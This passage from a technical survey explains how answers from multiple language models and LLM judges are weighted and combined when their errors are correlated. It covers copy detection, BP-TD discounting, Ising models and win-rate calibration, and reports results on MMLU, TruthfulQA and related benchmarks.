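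Routers can also use the text of the question, but they didn't get much closer to the oracle's accuracy. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and the oracle 96.7%. Chen tried four routers, and none clearly improved on always asking the best model. The most successful captured an estimated 9% of the possible gain, with an interval from −67% to 50%. Another had GPT-5-mini read a summary of each model's strengths, but it sent every question to the same model.

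*Hidden Clones* (2026) found a similar gap among 17 models that answer questions about images. The best model was right 86.29% of the time, a calibrated vote 86.70% and the oracle 95.06%, so the vote captured less than 5% of the possible gain. Five of the 17 models belonged to one family, and their shared errors helped outvote the best model's correct answers.

The ceiling is still useful for ruling out large gains from weighting. If the best model is right on 94% of questions and all models fail on the same 5%, no weighting method can beat the best model by more than one percentage point. Measuring these rates requires questions with known answers.

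### Choosing models that fail on different questions

If errors were independent, the best pool of a given size would be the most accurate models, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves for two-option questions. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model can be more useful than a stronger one if it fails on different questions.

The paper's selection method adds one model at a time, choosing the one whose answers provide the most new information about the truth. On medical questions, the five models it chose had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate. The most accurate model alone had an error rate of about 16.9%, so adding the next four by accuracy did not reduce errors. On MMLU, the method's error rate with six models was 14.1%, against 14.9%.

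These gains depended on labeled data. The method used 80% of the questions, with their answers, to estimate how informative each model was and to learn the most likely correct answer for each combination of votes. Larger pools of models have more combinations, many of them rare, and the error rate on MMLU rose to about 17.1% with all 13 models.

Choosing models only for diversity can bring in weak ones. A simpler rule that penalised similar answers started with GPT-5-chat, which was right 83.1% of the time on the medical questions, then added two models with accuracies of 66.0% and 66.8%. The ensemble's error rate never fell much below 17.3%. Chen found the same problem with unweighted votes. Across all 455 groups of three from his pool of 15 models, the vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard benchmark, and two points less on the easier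 mix.

The comparison is fairer when the models are about equally good. Chen chose six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, and compared votes among three of them with votes among three samples from the best one. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated samples. Votes among different models scored 2.7 points higher on average. The 2.0-point advantage on MATH-500 was not statistically significant.

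#### Models from different families

Choosing models from different developers is an obvious way to look for diversity, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are e₁ and e₂, the rate is

e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

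If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, which are averages within and across families, in 15 models. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to determine whether it represents a claim as true. With one type of probe, joint errors were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another, they were 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them, even though the correlation was again lower across families. Joint errors for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the developer's name is a poor guide to which models to combine.

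#### Measuring diversity without labels

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for diversity in how models write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file-compression program. Two answers share structure if they take up much less space when compressed together than separately. To remove the effects of length and character choice, they also compressed scrambled versions of the answers and kept only the part of the distance between answers that the scrambled versions couldn't account for.

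They then compared the 200 most diverse pools of five models with other pools of similar capability. An answer needed at least three of the five votes to win. These are the averages over ten benchmarks, per 100 questions:

| | Most diverse pools | Pools of similar capability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Diversity prevented about one wrong answer in ten. About two thirds of that reduction corresponded to more correct answers, and the rest to more questions without a majority. The 95% interval for the gain in correct answers is 0.1 to 1.6 per 100 questions, so the benefit is real but could be very small. The method based on information about the truth required an answer key, but selecting pools for diversity did not.

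Diversity was most strongly linked to fewer shared wrong answers on two benchmarks with difficult questions. After controlling for capability and similarity in meaning, the rank correlation was −0.45 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, and −0.34 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with an average of −0.22 across all ten benchmarks. But these correlations describe pairs of models, and a diverse pool can vote correctly on a very hard question only if enough of its members know the answer.

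## Truth discovery when models share errors

Weights estimated without labels depend on agreement, so similar models can get large weights by agreeing with each other. An unweighted vote already overcounts such a group. Weighting may also rate the group's members as the most reliable models in the pool, which can make the weighted vote less accurate than the unweighted one.

### How a group of similar models gains weight

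Suppose five models answer two-option questions. Two are copies of each other and are right 60% of the time, while the other three are independent and right 80% of the time. The copies are a minority, and the unweighted vote is right 80.0% of the time. With an unlimited supply of questions, EM for the one-coin model, starting from the vote shares, gives these estimates:

| Round | Reliability of each copy | Reliability of each other model | Probability of the copies' answer when the other three all disagree |
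|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 70% | 39% |
| 2 | 81% | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 88% | 65% | 90% |
| 4 | 97% | 58% | over 99% |
| Limit | 100% | 56% | 100% |

Each copy's answer always gets at least one other vote, so in the first round the copies look slightly better than the stronger models. Their answers then get more weight, which makes the copies look even better. From the second round on, the two copies outvote the other three models combined, and the vote's accuracy drops to 60%.

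Most of this damage comes from the wrong reliability estimates. Log-odds weights based on the true reliabilities would also count the copies twice, but the copies' combined weight would be only 0.81, compared with 1.39 for each of the stronger models. The vote would then be right 89.6% of the time.

Real pools are rarely this extreme. With the nine judges that were worth about two independent votes, Kohli found that Dawid–Skene scored 70.7% on the main set of sentence pairs, while the unweighted vote scored 72.0%. On another dataset, Dawid–Skene led 89.5% to 88.7%.

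### Detecting copies by their mistakes

Database researchers faced the same problem with websites that copy from one another. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) illustrates it with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Source 1 is always right. Sources 4 and 5 copy from Source 3, and Source 5 adds one new error. The table keeps the paper's abbreviations.

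| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy | Correct answers | Matches with the unweighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW | 1 | 4 |

The unweighted vote gets three of the five researchers wrong. Scoring sources by their agreement with that vote makes Sources 3 and 4 look perfect and ranks Source 1 below Source 5, the least accurate source. Reweighting by agreement therefore "further strengthens the wrong information", as Dong and colleagues put it.

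Their remedy relies on shared mistakes. Two good sources will often give the same true answer without any copying, because there is only one. If there are many possible false answers, two independent sources will rarely choose the same one. Let ε be the error rate of a source that works independently, and c the share of a copier's answers that it copies. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that one of two sources copies from the other are

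prior odds × T^(shared true answers) × F^(shared false answers) × (1 − c)^(different answers)

where T = 1 + cε/(1 − ε) and F = 1 − c + c(K − 1)/ε. For four-option questions with ε = 0.2 and c = 0.8, T is 1.2 and F is 12.2, so one shared false answer is about as much evidence of copying as 14 shared true ones. Each question on which the two sources differ divides the odds by five.

With these settings and the correct answers in the table, the evidence favours copying between Sources 3 and 4 by about 2,600 to 1. For Sources 1 and 2, the evidence is 14 to 1 against copying.

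A later version of the method multiplies each source's log-odds weight by the probability that it provided the answer independently. In Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, the test data came from 877 online bookstores that listed the authors of 1,263 books. On 100 books whose covers provided the reference answers, the results were:

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
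| Unweighted vote | 71% |
| Reliability only | 79% |
| Copying only | 83% |
| Reliability and copying | 87% |

Accounting for copying alone helped more than estimating reliability alone. Many small bookstores seemed to have copied from a few large ones, and the large ones were often wrong. A vote among the ten most copied stores got only 58% of the books right.

#### When the copies are the majority

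Copy detection needs to know which answers are false, but the method has to infer this from the same votes. If the copies win the vote, their shared mistakes count as true answers. In the five-source example, treating the unweighted vote as the truth reduces the evidence for copying between Sources 3 and 4 from 2,600:1 to 2.5:1. Sources 1 and 2, the two best, now share two "false" answers (MSR for Dewitt and Google for Halevy), so the odds favour copying by 7:1, which is higher than for the actual copies.

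To reduce this danger, Dong and colleagues start looking for copying in the first round, while the true answers are still uncertain. Otherwise, a source with many copies could dominate that round and hide the copying. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues add in their survey that shared mistakes are also a poor clue when sources copy from a good source, since they then have few mistakes to share.

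Shared false answers are weaker evidence of copying among language models. Unrelated models often choose the same plausible wrong option, so many pairs could look like copies. For voting, though, the cause of a shared mistake matters little, whether one model derives from the other or both learned the same misconception.

### Thirteen agents built on five models

Berti-Equille, a co-author of the copy-detection papers, returned to the problem in November 2026 with language models as the sources. The study calls each source an agent, meaning one configuration of a model. Some of its 13 agents answer directly, some take the most frequent of five sampled answers, some play a role such as "skeptic", and some use retrieved text. They all run on small open models with at most 14 billion parameters:

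| Base model | Agents | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 43–49% |
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 76–83% |
| Mistral | 1 | 63% |
| Phi-3.5 | 1 | 63% |
| Gemma 2 | 1 | 61% |

The largest group is therefore the weakest. The agents answered 160 questions from each of MMLU, SciQ (school science) and ARC-Challenge, and 100 from TruthfulQA, which offers popular misconceptions as wrong answers. Berti-Equille split each set in half at random 40 times and reported the average accuracy on the test halves.

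On MMLU, a reliability-weighted vote was right on 59.9% of questions and the unweighted vote on 62.4%. Two other methods that estimate reliability from agreement, CRH and Dawid–Skene, were right on 55.8% and 50.0%. With so few questions, it isn't surprising that only Dawid–Skene's loss was statistically significant.

The six Llama agents in effect decided Dawid–Skene's answers, even though they were a minority of the thirteen agents. Dawid–Skene gave the same answer as their plurality on 98.8% of questions, but that plurality was right only 47% of the time.

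A test on synthetic data rules out a faulty implementation as the cause. With 13 agents that made independent errors, Dawid–Skene was right on 99.2% of 160 questions, compared with 97.8% for the unweighted vote. The weights helped, as expected in theory, even though the agents' accuracies ranged from 30% to 92%.

### BP-TD: one vote per group, shared among its members

Berti-Equille's own method, BP-TD (belief propagation and truth discovery), adds a discount to the one-coin model. Each agent in a dependence group gets only a fraction of a vote, so the whole group counts as about one vote.

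Let dᵢ be the discount of agent i, between 0 and 1. As in EM, γⱼ(k) is the current probability that k is the true answer to question j. BP-TD calculates it from

log γⱼ(k) = a constant + the sum of dᵢvᵢ over the agents i with xᵢⱼ = k

where

vᵢ = E[log pᵢ] − E[log(1 − pᵢ)] + log(K − 1)

This vᵢ is the log-odds weight, except that BP-TD averages the logarithms over its uncertainty about the reliability pᵢ instead of using a single estimate. It describes that uncertainty with a beta distribution, which has two parameters:

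- αᵢ = α₀ + the sum of γⱼ(xᵢⱼ) over the questions agent i answered
- βᵢ = β₀ + the sum of 1 − γⱼ(xᵢⱼ) over the same questions

The starting values α₀ and β₀ act as counts of imaginary right and wrong answers, and the estimated reliability is αᵢ/(αᵢ + βᵢ). The method alternates between updating the answers and the reliabilities. When every dᵢ is 1, the method is a Bayesian version of the one-coin Dawid–Skene model.

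The discount cancels the double counting. If three identical agents vote for an answer, the ordinary calculation multiplies in the same evidence three times. With dᵢ = 1/3, each agent contributes the cube root of that evidence, so the three together contribute as much as one agent would. Berti-Equille describes this as a heuristic, because the discount isn't derived from a model of how agents come to share errors.

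In the pool with two copies, counting each copy as half a vote raises the accuracy of the first vote from 80.0% to 84.8%, with ties broken at random. If EM keeps applying this discount in later rounds, the two copies together count as one independent source. EM can then recover the true reliabilities, raising accuracy to 89.6%.

#### Forming the groups

BP-TD can form the groups without labels in two ways. The simpler way is to group agents by base model and set dᵢ to 1 divided by the number of agents in the group. Each Llama agent then has a sixth of a vote, each Qwen agent a quarter, and each of the other three agents a full vote. Suppose all six Llama agents choose A, while the Qwen agents and Mistral choose B. A wins the unweighted vote six to five, but B wins two to one after discounting.

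If nobody knows which models the agents use, BP-TD can group them by how often they agree:

dᵢ = 1 / (1 + the number of other agents that agree with i often enough)

By default, two agents agree often enough if they give the same answer at least 75% of the time, which puts their agreement rate at least 50 percentage points above their disagreement rate. On MMLU, this rule recovered exactly the five base models. The rule ignores whether the shared answers are correct, so the discount still applies to a group whose answer wins the vote.

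Berti-Equille also tried grouping agents by shared errors, as in copy detection, and ran into the circularity described above. One test on the ARC questions added synthetic agents that all gave the same wrong answer. Once these agents dominated the vote, they no longer appeared to make errors, and accuracy fell to about 46%. Grouping by raw agreement kept accuracy at about 72%, and grouping by base model kept it at about 86%.

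### Results with and without the discount

| | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted vote | 62.4% | 96.9% | 65.0% | 84.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 50.0% | 96.9% | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| ISP | 63.9% | 96.9% | 52.6% | 85.3% |
| BP-TD, grouped by base model | 71.6% | 97.6% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
| BP-TD, grouped by agreement | 71.6% | 96.9% | 61.5% | 83.2% |
| Best agent, chosen with labels | 82.3% | 97.6% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

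On MMLU, both versions of BP-TD beat the unweighted vote by 9.2 percentage points without using labels. This was the only benchmark on which any voting method had a statistically significant lead over the unweighted vote. On SciQ, nearly every agent was right, which left few errors to correct. The 3.2-point gain on ARC could be due to chance.

A larger test on 10,000 MMLU questions also found a gain, but a smaller one. BP-TD with agents grouped by base model scored 70.7%, compared with 67.4% for the unweighted vote, or about 320 more correct answers. The agents ran at lower numerical precision in this test and were closer to one another in accuracy, which could explain the smaller gain. Without the discount, the same method scored 63.3%.

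#### What iteration adds

In the first round, all agents have the same estimated reliability and therefore the same vᵢ, so the result is a vote weighted only by the discounts. With agents grouped by base model, this first vote was already right 71.7% of the time on MMLU, and further rounds changed almost nothing. The gain therefore came almost entirely from knowing which agents belonged together rather than from estimating their reliability.

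Without discounts, the first round is an ordinary unweighted vote. Iterating lowered accuracy from 62.4% to 51.3% over an average of 18 rounds, as the Llama agents gained weight much as the two copies did in the example.

Iteration does provide a ranking of the agents. On all 160 MMLU questions, BP-TD's estimates had a rank correlation of +0.94 with the agents' true accuracy, where +1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a completely reversed one. For Dawid–Skene and CRH the correlation was −0.62 because both methods ranked the Llama agents first, so anyone using their estimates to choose which agents to keep would have kept the worst ones.

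BP-TD's correlation fell to +0.68 on the 10,000 questions, while the older methods again had negative correlations. On SciQ and TruthfulQA, its rankings varied too much between splits to be useful. Its estimates also aren't calibrated, so an estimated reliability of 80% doesn't mean that the agent is right 80% of the time.

### When the discount makes the vote worse

On TruthfulQA, BP-TD scored 3.5 to 6.4 points below the unweighted vote. Neither loss is statistically significant, but there is no sign of a gain. The discount may explain the lower scores, because it cut the Qwen agents' four votes to one even though they were right 74% to 81% of the time. Mistral, Phi and Gemma kept their full votes but were right only 44% to 56% of the time, about as often as the Llama agents. On MMLU, those three had been clearly better than the Llama agents. The models had probably also seen some of the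 benchmark questions in training, which could have changed the errors they share.

The makeup of the pool matters a great deal. Berti-Equille tested 713 smaller pools on each benchmark, made from the same agents. Some were random selections, and others contained all four Qwen agents as the largest group. The table compares BP-TD, grouped by base model, with the unweighted vote:

| Largest group in the pool | MMLU | ARC |
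|---|---|---|
| Not the most accurate group (random pools) | better in 98% of pools | better in 87% |
| The most accurate group (random pools) | worse in 84% | worse in 77% |
| The most accurate group (pools built around Qwen) | worse in 87% | worse in 94% |

On MMLU, the median gain in the first row was 10 points, and the median losses in the other two rows were 3 and 5 points. On TruthfulQA, BP-TD did worse in most pools of each kind.

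The losses occur because several good models that agree are often right, and the discount discards most of their votes. In another test, Berti-Equille added ten slightly altered copies of the strongest Qwen agent to the full pool. The unweighted vote on MMLU rose from 61.2% to 80.8%, because the copies now dominated it. BP-TD stayed at 71% to 72%, since it still counted the whole family as about one vote. Without the discount, the method reached 82.5%, because the self-reinforcement that had favoured the Llama agents now favoured the best agent in the pool.

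BP-TD could make up for this by giving a strong group a higher estimated reliability, so that its vote can outweigh several poor ones. But in the main tests with the default groups, iteration changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

#### No test without labels

The amount of agreement among agents isn't enough to predict whether the discount will help. Agreement was nearly the same on MMLU, where the discount helped, as on TruthfulQA, where it didn't. The effect depends on whether the agents agree on true answers or on false ones.

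Berti-Equille tried two other label-free indicators on all 2,852 pools: how often the largest group's answer matched that of the remaining agents, and how often BP-TD changed the result of the unweighted vote. A good indicator would usually rank a pool where the discount helps above one where it hurts. Over all four benchmarks, the two indicators did so only 53% and 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

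Better indicators may exist, but votes alone can't identify the correct answer in every case, as the earlier example of a tempting wrong answer showed. The remaining cases require outside knowledge, such as a few known answers or a good reason to trust one of the models.

### What twenty labels can do

A few labels helped more than the discount did. Berti-Equille selected the agent that did best on a small number of labelled questions and used only that agent for the rest. With 20 labels, this gave 80.5% on MMLU, compared with 71.1% for BP-TD. Five labels were enough to beat BP-TD on MMLU and the unweighted vote on TruthfulQA. On ARC it took 20 labels, and on SciQ the choice made almost no difference.

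Five questions are far too few to identify the best of 13 agents reliably, but any of the four Qwen agents would have been good enough. Each answered at least 75% of the MMLU questions correctly, more than BP-TD did with all 13 agents. If the models were closer in accuracy, choosing one based on 20 labels would often miss the best, but the loss in accuracy would also be smaller.

The same labels were much less useful for adjusting the vote. Using ten labels to tune BP-TD's threshold for grouping agents by agreement gave 66.9% accuracy on MMLU, while a rule that sets the threshold without labels gave 71.3%. Tuning became worthwhile at about 40 labels. With 80, it raised accuracy to 75.1%, mainly because the strongest Qwen agent was usually separated from its group and kept a full vote. Giving BP-TD the answers to some questions and letting it infer the rest barely helped, even when 20% of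 the answers were given.

If the largest group does best on the labelled questions, there is little reason to discount it. BP-TD is therefore most useful when nobody can label even 20 questions and there is good reason to think the largest group is weak, for example because it consists of many versions of a small, cheap model.

### Other corrections and what they must know

#### One vote per cluster

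A simpler correction counts each group's most common answer as one vote. Berti-Equille found that this scored 67.2% on MMLU with the same five groups, compared with 71.6% for BP-TD. If a group of six models splits four to two, the simpler method discards the minority answer, while BP-TD counts it as a third of a vote. These fractions also break ties between groups.

*Hidden Clones* tested a similar method on its 17 models that answer questions about images. Each model family cast one vote, weighted by the family's accuracy on labelled questions. On questions where the best model had been correct but outvoted, the method was right 18% to 26% of the time. Such questions made up only 1.5% to 6.5% of all questions, however, and on one benchmark the losses on easier questions cancelled the gain. Compared with log-odds weights that ignored families, one vote per family was slightly better on one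 of three benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two. The biggest loss, 0.6 points, was on reading text in images, where the largest family was strong and some small families were very weak.

A milder discount, which divided each model's weight by the size of its family raised to the power 0.4, was safer. With it, a family of five equally good models counted as about 2.6 votes instead of five or one. Combined with a bonus for families with a strong member, this discount beat the weights that ignored families on all three benchmarks, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

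#### Correlation-aware fusion

A discount treats all agreement within a group as redundant. Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues (2015), in *Fusing Data with Correlations*, show that agreement can also be worth more than independent votes would be. Suppose each of three sources makes 80% of the true claims in some domain and 20% of the false ones. If a claim is as likely to be true as false beforehand, the odds that it is true when all three make it depend on how they are related:

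| Relation between the three sources | Odds that their shared claim is true |
|---|---|
| Independent | 64 to 1 |
| Identical copies | 4 to 1 |
| Make the same true claims, but err independently | 100 to 1 |
| Make the same false claims, but find true ones independently | 2.6 to 1 |

Copy detection and BP-TD would lower the weight of the sources in the third row because those sources agree so often, when they should raise it. Three models that learned the same correct facts but make different mistakes would be an example of such sources.

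To tell these cases apart, Pochampally and colleagues estimate how often each combination of sources makes the same true claims and the same false ones, which requires labelled examples. The number of these rates doubles with each additional source and reaches 16,382 for 13 sources, so larger pools need approximations. On the 160 MMLU questions, correlation-aware fusion scored 74.3%, about the same as BP-TD with a tuned threshold, but its accuracy varied almost twice as much across splits.

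#### Ising models

An Ising model, originally a model of magnetism, describes how strongly each pair of sources tends to vote together. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* applies it to yes-or-no questions. If Jᵢ is 1 when source i votes "yes" and 0 when it votes "no", the log-odds that "yes" is true are

b + the sum of aᵢJᵢ over all sources + the sum of cᵢₕJᵢJₕ over all pairs

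The term cᵢₕ can reduce the combined weight of two sources that often make the same mistake. If the dependence between each pair is equally strong whichever answer is true, the pair terms cancel and the best rule is again a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence.

When the links between sources depend on the true answer, weights based on independence can fail however many sources there are. Suppose that when the answer is "no", sources vote almost independently, with a moderate majority for "no". When it is "yes", they nearly all vote together, usually for "yes" but sometimes for "no". A nearly unanimous "no" is evidence for "yes", because questions whose answer is "no" produce more mixed votes. The paper proves that in such a case the best rule's error rate falls to zero as sources are added, but that of independence-based weights does not, even if every source is better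 than chance.

The method learns these links with EM and needs no labels, but it does need many questions. With six models and 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled training questions per task, the results were:

| | Unweighted vote | Weights assuming independence | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a text to a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity of comments | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Accuracy of summaries | 60% | 61% | 68% |

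These gains are much larger than those from the independence-based weights. But six models form only 15 pairs, while 13 form 78, and the version in the paper handles only two answer options. For the MMLU questions, Berti-Equille used an approximation that scored 62.0%, no better than the unweighted vote. This result is weak evidence of how well the original method would do with more questions and fewer options.

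Pair terms also can't represent every kind of dependence. In the earlier example of three models with a shared misconception, two of them should outvote an unrelated fourth model but all three together should not, and no combination of weights and pair terms produces that rule.

#### Hidden groups

*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) detects strongly dependent sources without labels, then combines them with a model that allows for the dependence. The model assigns each source to one group and gives each group its own hidden answer, as *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) explains. These hidden answers are independent given the truth, and each source depends on the truth only through its group's hidden answer. Unlike a fixed discount, such a model can in principle learn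 that a large group is also reliable.

The weak point is the assumption that each source belongs to exactly one group. The Ising paper argues that this assumption rarely fits language models, whose training data, architectures and prompts overlap in many ways. A model could share its architecture with one group and much of its training data with another.

#### Comparing the requirements

The table shows what each correction needs besides the votes and how it did in Berti-Equille's test on 160 MMLU questions. That study didn't test the hidden-group model. *CARE* (2026), which combines the scores of language models that act as judges, reached 58.0% in the same test.

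| Correction | What it must know | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (unweighted vote) | nothing | 62.4% |
| Copy detection, two versions | which answers are false, which it infers from the votes | 53.0% and 57.0% |
| One vote per cluster | a threshold for agreement | 67.2% |
| BP-TD | the base models, or a threshold for agreement | 71.6% |
| Correlation-aware fusion | how often sources share true and false claims | 74.3% |
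| Ising model (approximation) | how strongly each pair votes together | 62.0% |

Knowing each model's base model helps predict shared errors when one company runs many versions of a few models, but it may be of little use for a pool with one model from each leading developer. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same questions.

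Kohli also used labelled questions to calculate weights directly from the correlations between the judges' errors. These weights clearly helped on one dataset but did worse than the unweighted vote on another. Grouping by agreement has a different problem in such a pool, because strong models often agree just because they are right. In the synthetic test with independent agents, the discount for agreement lowered BP-TD's accuracy to 98.3%, compared with 99.2% for Dawid–Skene. With leading models, the discount could mainly reduce the weights of the best ones, but Berti-Equille tested only small open models.

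## Weighting models that judge whether an answer is true

Language models can also judge answers instead of giving their own. A judge model receives a question with a proposed answer and replies "true" or "false", or gives a score. Developers use these judgments to choose among several answers, label training data and compare other models.

Judges give a verdict of true or false on every question, including open-ended ones, so we can estimate separately how often each judge accepts false answers and how often it rejects true ones.

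### Two error rates per judge

Write tᵢ for the probability that judge i accepts a true answer, fᵢ for the probability that it accepts a false one, and π for the share of answers that are true. If errors are conditionally independent, the log-odds that an answer is true are

log[π/(1 − π)] + the sum of log(tᵢ/fᵢ) over the judges that accept it + the sum of log[(1 − tᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ)] over those that reject it

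Suppose three lenient judges each accept 95% of true answers and 40% of false ones. An acceptance adds only 0.87 to the log-odds that an answer is true, while a rejection subtracts 2.48. If half of all answers are true, and two judges accept an answer that the third rejects, the log-odds are −0.75, so the best verdict is "false", even though most of the judges accepted the answer. If 80% of answers are true, the log-odds start at log 4, or 1.39, and the best verdict is "true".

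EM can estimate the error rates and π together from unlabelled verdicts if there are at least three judges. Three judges' verdicts form eight possible patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, while two judges give only three numbers for five unknowns. Ruling out the mirror-image solution again requires an extra assumption, such as that most judges do better than chance.

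### Correcting estimated win rates

Sometimes the unknown share is what people want to know. When judges compare replies from two models, the first model's win rate is the share of questions on which its reply is better. Counting verdicts gives a biased estimate of it. If the true win rate is p, and a judge is right with probability q₀ when the first reply is better and q₁ when the second is, the judge prefers the first model on a share of questions equal to

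k = pq₀ + (1 − p)(1 − q₁)

With a judge that is right 80% of the time in both cases, a model that really wins 80% of comparisons appears to win only 68%. More questions don't reduce this error, but anyone who knows the judge's accuracies can solve for p:

p = (k + q₁ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Small errors in the accuracies greatly change the estimate of the true win rate. If the observed win rate is 68%, accuracies of 80% give a true win rate of 80%, accuracies of 70% give 95%, and accuracies of 65% give 110%, which is impossible.

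Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, estimate p, q₀ and q₁ together with a Bayesian Dawid–Skene model. It starts with every win rate equally likely and a mild preference for accuracies above one half, then samples combinations of values that fit the verdicts. They tested it on six datasets with human preferences. For the three with stories and summaries, the judges were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, with three prompts each. The table shows the average error of the estimated win rate, in percentage points:

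| Dataset | Raw win rate | Corrected without human labels | Corrected with labels from other comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA (stories) | 7.9 | 13.2 | 8.1 |
| OpenMEVA-MANS (stories) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 16.7 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| LLMBar (instructions) | 14.2 | 13.8 | – |
| LLMEval² (instructions) | 17.8 | 15.6 | – |
| MT-Bench (instructions) | 16.2 | 18.8 | – |

Without labels, the correction reduced the error on three datasets, left it unchanged on one and increased it on two. The average error across all six rose slightly, from 13.2 to 13.4 points. Shared errors may be one reason, since the six judges were two models with three prompts each and so were not fully independent.

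A judge's accuracy on other comparisons also has to be similar to its accuracy on the new one. With one prompt, Gemini agreed with people on 80% of the pairs where they preferred the first system's text, but on only 43% of the pairs where they preferred the second's. Gao and colleagues explain that when one system is much better, judges easily recognise its successes but often miss its failures.

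Human labels for about 30% of the pairs being compared were generally enough to improve on the raw win rate. But those labels could also be used alone to estimate the win rate. If people judge 100 randomly chosen pairs, the standard error for a win rate of 80% is only 4 points, less than most of the errors in the table.

### SkillAggregation: adding the text of the answer

The share π treats all answers as equally likely to be true before the verdicts come in. SkillAggregation, the method of Sun and colleagues, replaces it with a separate probability sⱼ for each answer, estimated from the text:

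1. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reads the question and answer and produces sⱼ.
2. The method predicts that judge i will accept the answer with probability tᵢsⱼ + fᵢ(1 − sⱼ).
3. Training adjusts GPT-2 and the judges' error rates until these predictions fit the judges' actual outputs as well as possible.
4. The final decision uses the log-odds formula, with sⱼ in place of π.

No step requires knowing which answers are true. The method relies on GPT-2 predicting the judges' verdicts from the text mainly by recognising whether an answer is true. If the judges all favoured confident wording, GPT-2 could learn to recognise that wording instead.

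Some judges report near-certain probabilities even when they are wrong, which would inflate their estimated skill. Training therefore includes a penalty proportional to (tᵢ − fᵢ)². The difference tᵢ − fᵢ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In a variant called SkillAggregation-X, the error rates also depend on the text, so a judge's skill can vary by topic.

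Sun and colleagues used eight to ten models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to judge 20,000 dialogue replies from HaluEval, half of them hallucinated, and 5,918 answers to TruthfulQA questions. The models also predicted which of two replies people preferred for about 34,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena.

| | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 76.3% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
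| Unweighted vote | 76.2% | 67.5% | 63.9% |
| Dawid–Skene | 76.8% | 67.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate the unweighted vote | 78.8% | 67.3% | 63.8% |
| SkillAggregation-X | 81.1% | 68.8% | 64.4% |
| Best single judge | 76.6% | 69.8% | 64.7% |

The large gain on HaluEval is only partly due to weighting. Training GPT-2 to imitate the unweighted vote was enough to produce more than half of it, probably because the text contains clues to which replies are hallucinated. On the other two tasks, the best single judge was more accurate than SkillAggregation-X. With five larger judges of around 70 billion parameters, SkillAggregation-X beat the unweighted vote by 4.0, 0.9 and 0.1 points.

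Sun and colleagues did use some labelled examples in the experiment: 250 per task to choose settings, and a small number to exclude judges whose accuracy was close to chance. With only 1,000 answers to learn from, the method didn't reliably beat the unweighted vote.

Some of the weaker judges on Chatbot Arena consistently preferred whichever reply came first. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results raised the accuracy of the plain average from 63.2% to 66.8%, more than any of the weights had. It also cut Dawid–Skene's lead over the unweighted vote from 0.8 to 0.1 points. Much of that lead apparently came from correcting for position, which Dawid–Skene can do because it has two error rates per judge.

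### AGORA: weights for numerical scores

Judges often give scores, such as 1 to 5. Dawid–Skene can treat each score as a separate class, but this loses the fact that 4 is closer to 5 than 1 is. It also requires a 5 × 5 confusion matrix for each judge, which has 20 free parameters.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, needs only five. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate people's abilities from test answers. Each item j, such as a summary, has a hidden quality θⱼ, and

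P(judge i gives item j a score of at least k) = σ(αᵢθⱼ − βᵢₖ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

The number αᵢ measures the judge's reliability, and if it is near zero, the judge's scores hardly depend on quality. The thresholds βᵢₖ describe how strict the judge is, so a 4 from a strict judge can indicate higher quality than a 4 from a lenient one.

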